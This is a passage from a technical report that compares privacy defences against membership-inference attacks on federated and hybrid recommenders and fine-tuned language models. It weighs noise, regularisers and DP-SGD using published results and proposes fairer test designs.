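recommendation loss + μ‖V_i − V‖,

where V contains the item vectors the server sent and V_i the phone's version after training. The penalty keeps the shared vectors close to where they started, so the private user vector has to do more of the learning.

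The table shows the attack's F1 score, followed by HR@10. The F1 score combines the share of the server's guesses that are correct with the share of real interactions the server finds. Random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.20.

| Recommender and data | No defence | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 | Penalty, μ = 0.1 | Penalty, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.59 / 0.369 | 0.40 / 0.296 | 0.25 / 0.170 | 0.26 / 0.361 | 0.21 / 0.353 |
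| NCF, Steam games | 0.67 / 0.665 | 0.33 / 0.452 | 0.22 / 0.222 | 0.39 / 0.601 | 0.21 / 0.596 |
| NCF, Amazon phones | 0.65 / 0.218 | 0.29 / 0.151 | 0.21 / 0.122 | 0.48 / 0.214 | 0.32 / 0.212 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.39 / 0.407 | 0.28 / 0.366 | 0.24 / 0.314 | 0.21 / 0.408 | 0.17 / 0.387 |
| LightGCN, Steam games | 0.60 / 0.694 | 0.34 / 0.689 | 0.22 / 0.512 | 0.47 / 0.658 | 0.22 / 0.547 |
| LightGCN, Amazon phones | 0.43 / 0.180 | 0.26 / 0.172 | 0.22 / 0.156 | 0.23 / 0.192 | 0.33 / 0.162 |

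For NCF on MovieLens and Steam, the penalty was clearly better. It brought the attack down to about the level of guessing and lowered HR@10 by 4% and 10%, whereas the strongest noise lowered it by 54% and 67%. On the Amazon data, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly but protected less, and the attack's F1 score never fell below 0.31.

The results for LightGCN are more mixed. On Steam, noise of 0.01 reduced the F1 score to 0.34 and lowered HR@10 by less than 1%. The penalty with μ = 0.7 left the F1 score at 0.42 and lowered HR@10 by 20%. Noise was therefore the better defence on Steam, unless a service wanted to reduce the attack to chance.

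The paper's summary makes the penalty look better than these numbers do. Yuan and colleagues divide the change in F1 by the change in HR@10, and treat a high ratio as a sign of protection with little loss of accuracy. For NCF on MovieLens, the penalty scores 71 and noise scores 1.7. But at that setting of the penalty, HR@10 rose slightly, from 0.369 to 0.374, and the formula treats any change as a loss, so a larger improvement would have lowered the score. For NCF on the Amazon data, the penalty scores 69 at a setting that left F1 at 0.31, whereas noise reduced it to 0.21.

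The survey by He and colleagues cites a 65% loss of recommendation accuracy from noise in this experiment, which is close to the worst of the six cases. In the best case, LightGCN on the Amazon data, the strongest noise brought the attack's performance close to chance and reduced recommendation accuracy by 13%.

### Small updates can still reveal a choice

Noise of 0.001, the smallest amount in the experiment, reduced the F1 score for NCF on MovieLens only from 0.59 to 0.55. The size of the updates helps to explain why. The phones trained for 20 passes with an optimiser whose steps are around 0.001, so each number in an item vector could move by roughly 0.02. Noise of 0.001 hardly obscures a movement of that size, while noise of 0.1 is several times larger than the movement.

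The penalty makes the movements smaller, but the server still receives exact numbers. In a recommender that predicts with a dot product, a real interaction initially moves the item's vector towards the user's vector, and a blank moves it away. The server does not have the user's vector, but it could detect that about a fifth of the changed items moved one way and the rest moved the opposite way. This pattern would remain if the penalty shrank every movement tenfold, but not if it stopped the vectors from moving at all.

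Updates from NCF and LightGCN are harder to read than this. Still, a server that knew about the penalty could include it when training its imitation of the phone's model. Yuan and colleagues do not report such an attack, so their results may overestimate the protection the penalty provides.

The two defences could also be combined, though the published experiment tests them only separately. If a penalty keeps updates small, the phone can clip them to a small length without losing much information. A given ε would then require less noise, and the phone would have a formal guarantee.

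### Attackers with more information

The attack by Yuan and colleagues examines one upload at a time, but a phone may send many during training, and independent noise partly cancels when an attacker combines several of them. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *United We Defend* that existing defences in federated learning, which each device usually applies on its own, are ineffective against strong attacks that follow the model throughout training. They studied federated learning in general rather than recommenders, but repeated uploads from the same person are normal in both.

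An attacker can also pool information from different people. In their survey, He and colleagues describe CiCo-MIA, a 2026 attack by Jinyin Chen and colleagues that uses interaction data from several phones to build a shadow recommender. The attack then estimates how the recommender would behave without certain user-item links, to remove the influence of other interactions that could mislead the attack. He and colleagues report that CiCo-MIA kept about 30% of its performance under local differential privacy, and they describe it as still effective.

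That figure is hard to judge without knowing which measure was used and how much noise was added. An F1 score of 0.67 reduced to 30% of its value would be 0.20, the score for random guessing in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. If the attack instead kept 30% of its advantage over guessing, it would still reveal some information. In either case, the noise removed most of the attack's performance, so the result is at least as much evidence for the defence as against it.

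### Noise on people's histories

Chi and colleagues tested noise against their 2026 attack on hybrid recommenders. They added Gaussian noise to the interaction histories of the members, and describe this as user-level differential privacy. For DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K, the attack's accuracy changed as follows:

| ε | Attack accuracy | Highest accuracy the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | No limit |
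| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% |

At ε = 1 and ε = 0.5, the attack did better on a balanced test than differential privacy with a very small δ allows. Either the noise did not provide the stated guarantee, or the test did not compare people who differed only in whether they were in the training data.

Both explanations are plausible. A MovieLens-100K user has rated about 106 films on average. If that history is stored as a row of zeros and ones, hiding it at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 38 on each entry. Noise of that size would leave hardly any trace of a person's choices, so an attack based on those choices could not be right 80% of the time. The test is also questionable because only the members' histories received noise, and the earlier doubts about how the recommender treated non-members apply here too.

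The paper does not report how good the recommendations were after adding noise, so the attack may have failed at ε = 0.1 because the recommender no longer personalised anything. That failure and the attack's success at larger values of ε are both weak evidence about a recommender trained with a valid guarantee.

### Social links and ordinary regularisers

Some recommenders also learn from friendships, on the assumption that friends have similar tastes. The survey by He and colleagues describes Socially Adversarial Learning (SAL), a defence that Xuhao Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025 to hide these links. Like RGL, it trains a simulated attacker and penalises the recommender when the attacker's outputs differ between linked and unlinked pairs of users. The penalty is

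√((m₊ − m₋)² + (s₊ − s₋)²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs for each group.

The two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation and still be distinguishable. Suppose the simulated attacker's output for linked pairs is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. For unlinked pairs, it is 0.5 with probability 3/4, and otherwise 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the penalty is zero, but the output reveals every pair's group.

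SAL's reported benefits are small. It improved protection by up to 6.0% and reduced recommendation performance by up to 9.7%. If the 6.0% is a relative fall in attack accuracy, as in the work on RGL, an attack that was right 80% of the time would still be right about 75% of the time. An attacker may also be able to guess a friendship from similar tastes, even if that friendship was never in the training data, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as MINER's.

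RGL, SAL and the penalty on phones' updates each target a specific attack. Ordinary regularisers would be simpler to use, and many services already have them. In their survey, He and colleagues list L2 penalties, dropout, early stopping and label smoothing as defences that researchers have studied in other fields, and describe work on using regularisation to defend recommenders as limited. The results for RGL therefore do not show how much protection a service would get from a stronger L2 penalty or from ending training earlier.

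The table below lists the direct comparisons and related tests. The attacks and measures of success differ, so only rows for the same attack and recommender are comparable. Ranges cover the three datasets in the federated experiments.

| Study | Attack and recommender | Defence | Attack success, before and after | Loss of recommendation accuracy | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | MINER, CKE on Amazon books | RGL | Accuracy 0.82 → 0.49 | 14% | None |
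| Zhong and colleagues | MINER, CKE on Amazon books | Noisy item vectors | Accuracy 0.82 → 0.49 | 58% | None stated |
| Zhong and colleagues | MINER, CKE on Amazon books | DP-SGD, ε from 0.1 to 5 | Accuracy 0.82 → 0.49 | 92% | DP, with δ and unit not stated |
| Yuan and colleagues | Curious server, federated NCF | Noise 0.1 | F1 0.59–0.67 → 0.21–0.25 | 44–67% | None (no clipping or ε) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Curious server, federated NCF | Update penalty, μ = 1 | F1 0.59–0.67 → 0.21–0.32 | 3–10% | None |
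| Yuan and colleagues | Curious server, federated LightGCN | Noise 0.1 | F1 0.39–0.60 → 0.22–0.24 | 13–26% | None (no clipping or ε) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Curious server, federated LightGCN | Update penalty, μ = 1 | F1 0.39–0.60 → 0.17–0.33 | 5–21% | None |
| Chen and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues | CiCo-MIA, federated recommender | Local noise | Keeps about 30% of its performance | Not given in the survey | Described as LDP, with no ε given |
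| Chi and colleagues | Reference-list attack, DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K | Noise on histories, ε = 1 | Accuracy 0.91 → 0.80 | Not reported | Described as user-level DP, but the attack exceeds its limit |
| Zhao and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues | Inference of social links, social recommender | SAL | Protection improves by up to 6.0% | Up to 9.7% | None |

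## Evidence from language and image models

Zhong and colleagues found that RGL reduced a recommender's accuracy far less than DP-SGD did, but their comparison has two weaknesses. Their attack can succeed by predicting users' taste, and they did not report results for an attacker who knew about the defence. Researchers who study image classifiers and language models have run better tests. In the best of these, they choose at random which records go into training, adapt the attack to each defence and tune DP-SGD for accuracy. None of the recommender experiments described so far includes all three steps.

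### Testing the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object to measuring an attack by its average success. They imagine a "defence" that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, but in a test on a million records, the attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by only one in a million, so the defence would look almost perfect.

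Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues examined 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA identified 4% of the training photographs on average, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs were mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

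Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries and 64 models, and included each canary in the training data of a random half of the models. This left 16,000 cases in which a canary was absent and an attack could raise a false alarm, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Most of the canaries were photographs with a random wrong label, which a model can reproduce reliably only by memorising it. Without a defence, these canaries were about as exposed as the most exposed real photograph.

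### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five defences that offer no privacy guarantee. They tuned DP-SGD, and each defence that had privacy settings, to leak as little as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy. They set no limit on ε for DP-SGD.

| Defence | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary photographs | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries and adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
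| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP (softened labels, hidden confidence) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps training loss above a minimum) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not train on the record) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised training, MoCo version | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Distillation through synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
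| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

HAMP and RelaxLoss most resemble the regularisers in this report. RelaxLoss reverses the direction of training when the average loss of a batch falls below a set level. This controls the average loss but not the loss on each record, which may be why the mislabelled photographs remained so exposed.

HAMP also replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order, which defeats an attack that relies on the scores. Aerni and colleagues bypassed this defence by running the model on 18 versions of each photograph, some shifted or flipped, and recording only whether it classified each one correctly. The pattern of correct and incorrect classifications helped to reveal which photographs were in the training data.

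SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. For each photograph, it uses only the predictions of models that did not train on that photograph. It failed because some of those models may have trained on a mislabelled near-duplicate, and they pass the wrong label on to the final model. In a recommender, viewers with nearly identical histories could expose each other in the same way.

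DP-SGD with an ε of 3,600 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, but it leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP at a similar accuracy. This advantage disappeared when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%. The attack then identified 63.2% of the canaries, and SELENA was both more accurate and less vulnerable to the attack.

The undefended model was trained with two common regularisers, an L2 penalty and randomly altered copies of the photographs, and the attack still found every canary. Aerni and colleagues did not test adversarial regularisation, the family that includes RGL, because earlier attacks had circumvented a well-known version of it.

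These results come from one dataset, and DP-SGD was trained with several refinements. One of them averages the gradient over eight altered copies of each photograph before clipping, and has no obvious equivalent for a film rating. A better attack on DP-SGD may also exist, though Aerni and colleagues knew of none that beat LiRA for an attacker who sees only the final model.

### Regularisers in language models

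Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, compared more than a dozen defences on language models. They fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on a small dataset containing sensitive details. They also proposed their own defence, a penalty that directly targets memorisation.

The method splits the data into two halves and trains a reference model on one half. It then trains the model for release, the target, on the other half. For each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates

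A = ln p_target − ln p_reference,

where p is the probability that each model gives the correct token. The target minimises

−ln p_target + w · max(0, A − τ),

where w sets the strength of the penalty and τ is a threshold, usually zero.

If the target model gives the next digit of somebody's phone number a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 10%, A is ln 9, or about 2.2. With w = 2, the penalty outweighs the ordinary loss, and training lowers the probability towards 10%. If both models give a common word 90%, A is zero and the target learns as usual. The penalty therefore works without labels marking which details are sensitive.

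The table shows results from two of the tests. The first used 3,268 student essays containing names, phone numbers and similar details. The second used 2,000 training examples, of which 20 asked for a random four-digit number that the model could only memorise. Loss measures prediction error on new text, so lower is better. Leakage is 2 × |AUC − 0.5| for the most successful of four membership scores, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

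| Defence | Essays: loss / leakage | Rare secrets: loss / leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3.5 / 0.71 | 0.012 / close to 1 |
| Dropout | 3.48 / 0.62 | 0.010 / 0.96 |
| RelaxLoss | 3.55 / 0.49 | 0.028 / 0.60 |
| DP with the Adam optimiser | 3.73 / 0.17 (ε = 8) | 0.050 / 0.14 (ε = 64) |
| LoRA | 3.42 / 0.19 | 0.010 / 0.17 |
| TRAP | 3.52 / 0.16 | 0.014 / 0.14 |
| TRAP with LoRA | 3.37 / 0.17 | 0.008 / 0.14 |

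Dropout barely reduced leakage, and a strong L2-style penalty left it at 0.98 on the rare secrets. Differential privacy brought leakage close to chance but lost much of the benefit of fine-tuning. On the essays, where the model's loss before fine-tuning was 3.91, private training kept less than half of the improvement. On the rare secrets, it raised the loss about fourfold.

TRAP did much better than either, but LoRA, a standard method that trains only a small set of added parameters, did nearly as well in these two tests. Leakage below about 0.17 on the essays and 0.27 on the rare secrets is within the range of chance, so the small differences between LoRA, TRAP and private training mean little. TRAP had a clearer advantage over LoRA in a third test, on medical cases, but that test had only 20 training records to detect. Limiting what a model can store may therefore be a useful defence in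 itself. The nearest equivalent in a recommender would be shorter user and item vectors.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested their own method and acknowledge that they did not try an attacker who adapts to it. The penalty lowers the probabilities of training tokens towards the reference model's, while ordinary training raises low ones, so training tokens might cluster unusually close to the reference. An attacker who could build a similar reference model might detect that cluster even if training and new tokens had the same average score. RelaxLoss also appeared safe until Aerni and colleagues tested it on the records most vulnerable to attack.

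The two studies tested DP-SGD with very different amounts of noise, which may be why they seem to disagree. The largest ε that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report is 256, whereas Aerni and colleagues used values in the thousands or higher. Tuning also mattered. On the rare secrets, models trained privately with batches of 256 had at least 14 times the loss of the undefended model. One model trained with batches of 1,024 and ε = 256 had only 1.6 times the loss, though its leakage was 0.51. *TRAP* provides good evidence that a moderate ε substantially worsens performance on small datasets, but it does not test the kind of DP-SGD that did best on photographs.

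### Early stopping and n-gram regularisation

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested early stopping by comparing, in 35 pairs of training runs, the model with the lowest validation loss against one trained for longer. Stopping early reduced the exposure of the secrets in 33 of the pairs, and lowered the average from 3.6 to 2.4 bits.

Early stopping helped least with rare secrets. When the 20 unusual examples were the only training data, validation loss stopped improving after one epoch. When they made up 1% of a larger dataset, the other examples kept improving the validation loss for several more epochs, and the model trained on the secrets again in each one. A recommender could have the same problem. Popular items dominate its validation score, so training may continue long after the model has begun to memorise the ratings of an obscure film.

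*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) suggests a different signal for when to stop training. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned language models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens from it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before validation results peaked.

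Slack and Al Moubayed found that a model usually reproduced many of a passage's n-grams (here, runs of four to six tokens) before it could repeat the passage exactly. Stopping training when the average n-gram score passed 20% reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. They also added an n-gram penalty to the training loss, which reduced memorisation by up to 40% and affected performance less than an existing method did.

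This is one of the more favourable results for regularisation, but exact repetition is easy to disrupt. If the penalty changes the model's top prediction for one token out of 20, the passage no longer counts as memorised. The model may still give the passage a much higher probability than it would have without training on it, and a membership attack could detect that. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested their own n-gram penalty against such attacks, and leakage on the essays was still 0.65. The two penalties differ, so this does not refute the earlier result.

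### Fewer updates or more noise

DP-SGD usually runs with larger batches than ordinary training, so it makes fewer updates per epoch. Someone comparing the two can therefore mistake an effect of fewer updates for an effect of the noise.

In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) separated these effects in four small language models. They fine-tuned the models on 3,000 synthetic reports of computer vulnerabilities, plus 20 canaries that each appeared ten times. Ordinary training used batches of 4 and about 2,400 updates. A second version used batches of 32 and about 300 updates, and stored the original model's weights in four bits each. The private versions added clipping and noise to the second version.

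The table gives the average exposure of the canaries in bits. An unseen canary would score about 1, and the maximum is 6.7.

| Training | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.49 | 3.60 | 4.48 | 4.98 |
| Fewer updates, no noise | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 2.51 | 2.92 |

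Nearly all of the drop came before Kapelinski and Kreutz added any noise. As a further check, they stopped ordinary training after 300 updates, which reproduced 66% to 132% of the drop, depending on the model, and 100% on average.

That check changes two things at once. With batches of 4, 300 updates cover only 1,200 records, so the model trains on each canary about four times instead of 30. Another of their experiments, which used batches of 32 without the four-bit storage, is more informative because the model still trained on each canary 30 times. It produced at least 93% of the drop in three models and about 40% in VaultGemma. Fewer updates can therefore reduce memorisation even when the model trains on each record just as often, probably because the model moves less from its starting point.

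The study does not show that noise is useless, because two of the models were already close to the minimum exposure before noise was added, which left little to improve. The stated ε also covers one record, whereas each canary appeared ten times. None of the models learned to rate the severity of a vulnerability well. Their F1 scores were between 0.19 and 0.28, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing, so the study cannot show how much any of the protection reduced accuracy.

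In the results on photographs, too, some of DP-SGD's advantage may come from lighter training. The DP-SGD run with 91% accuracy made 16 passes through the data, while the undefended run made 200. The DP-SGD run with 88% accuracy also made 200 passes, but because it used larger batches, it made only about 4,900 updates, compared with about 39,000 for the undefended run.

### A language model trained privately from the start

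VaultGemma, one of the four models above, is the largest test of a meaningful guarantee. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model entirely with DP-SGD, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, but this was only about 0.004% of the 13 trillion training tokens, so a noise multiplier of 0.61 was enough.

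Sinha and colleagues tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the passage. They found no exact or near-exact copies. The earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some passages.

The model performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 11% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. On easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. The drop is especially large on TriviaQA, as one would expect if DP-SGD mainly removes facts that appear in few documents, much as it weakens the vectors of rarely rated films.

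The guarantee has limits that would matter in a recommender. It treats repeated copies of a sequence as separate units, although some documents could appear up to seven times, and it does not protect everything one person wrote as a single unit. It also covers only the original training data, which is why the canaries that Kapelinski and Kreutz added later reached an exposure of 3.60 without private fine-tuning.

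### Applying these tests to recommenders

The testing methods carry over to recommenders more readily than the numerical results, because every photograph affects the same weights in an image classifier, while one item's vector in a recommender may depend on just three people. By the earlier rough calculation for a film with 20 ratings, one epoch in batches of 256 adds noise of about 145σC to the film's vector, while the signal is at most 20C. At the noise multiplier of 0.00625 that gave 91% accuracy on photographs, the noise would be only about 0.9C. With DP-SGD, an enormous ε might therefore preserve rare items far better than the budgets researchers have tested on recommenders.

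It would also hide them less well from someone who can read the embedding tables. If Ana is the only person who rated a documentary, her rating could move its vector by up to C in one epoch, while the noise in that direction would be only about 0.3C. The attackers did poorly against DP-SGD on photographs, but they could only query the finished model.

Each canary in the photograph experiments was also a single image, whereas someone attacking a recommender can combine the evidence from all of a person's ratings. However, most outsiders see only a ranked list, which reveals less than the probabilities used in many of these attacks. The result for HAMP suggests that relying on this limited output for protection is risky. An attacker could open several accounts with slightly different histories and check how often a film still appears.

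A fair comparison on a recommender would need at least these training runs:

1. The usual recommender, with its usual settings.
2. The same recommender with DP-SGD's batch size, learning rate and number of updates, but no clipping or noise.
3. The second run with clipping.
4. The third run with noise, once at a small ε and once with so little noise that accuracy matches the regularised models.
5. Each regulariser, including early stopping and shorter vectors, tuned to the same accuracy on both popular and rare items.

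Comparing the second run with the third and fourth would show what clipping and noise contribute beyond lighter training. The EANA experiments planted canaries in a recommender but did not include these controls.

The canaries also need to be interactions that an attacker can't guess from users' tastes. To test single interactions, researchers could pair random users with random unpopular items and include each pair in the training data of half the models. Nothing else in the data would predict these pairs, so an attacker could detect them only through their effect on training. The pairs should involve different users and items, because similar canaries would make each other less unusual.

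To test attacks on whole users, researchers could include or exclude each user's complete history at random. After training, they would compute a vector for every user from that user's history, so that people outside the training data also received personalised recommendations. This would avoid the generic lists that made early user-level attacks look so accurate. The attacker's shadow models should use the same defence as the target model.

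With 500 canaries, each defence would need about 64 models. That is feasible for a dataset the size of MovieLens-1M, where the RecPS experiments used about 500 shadow models.
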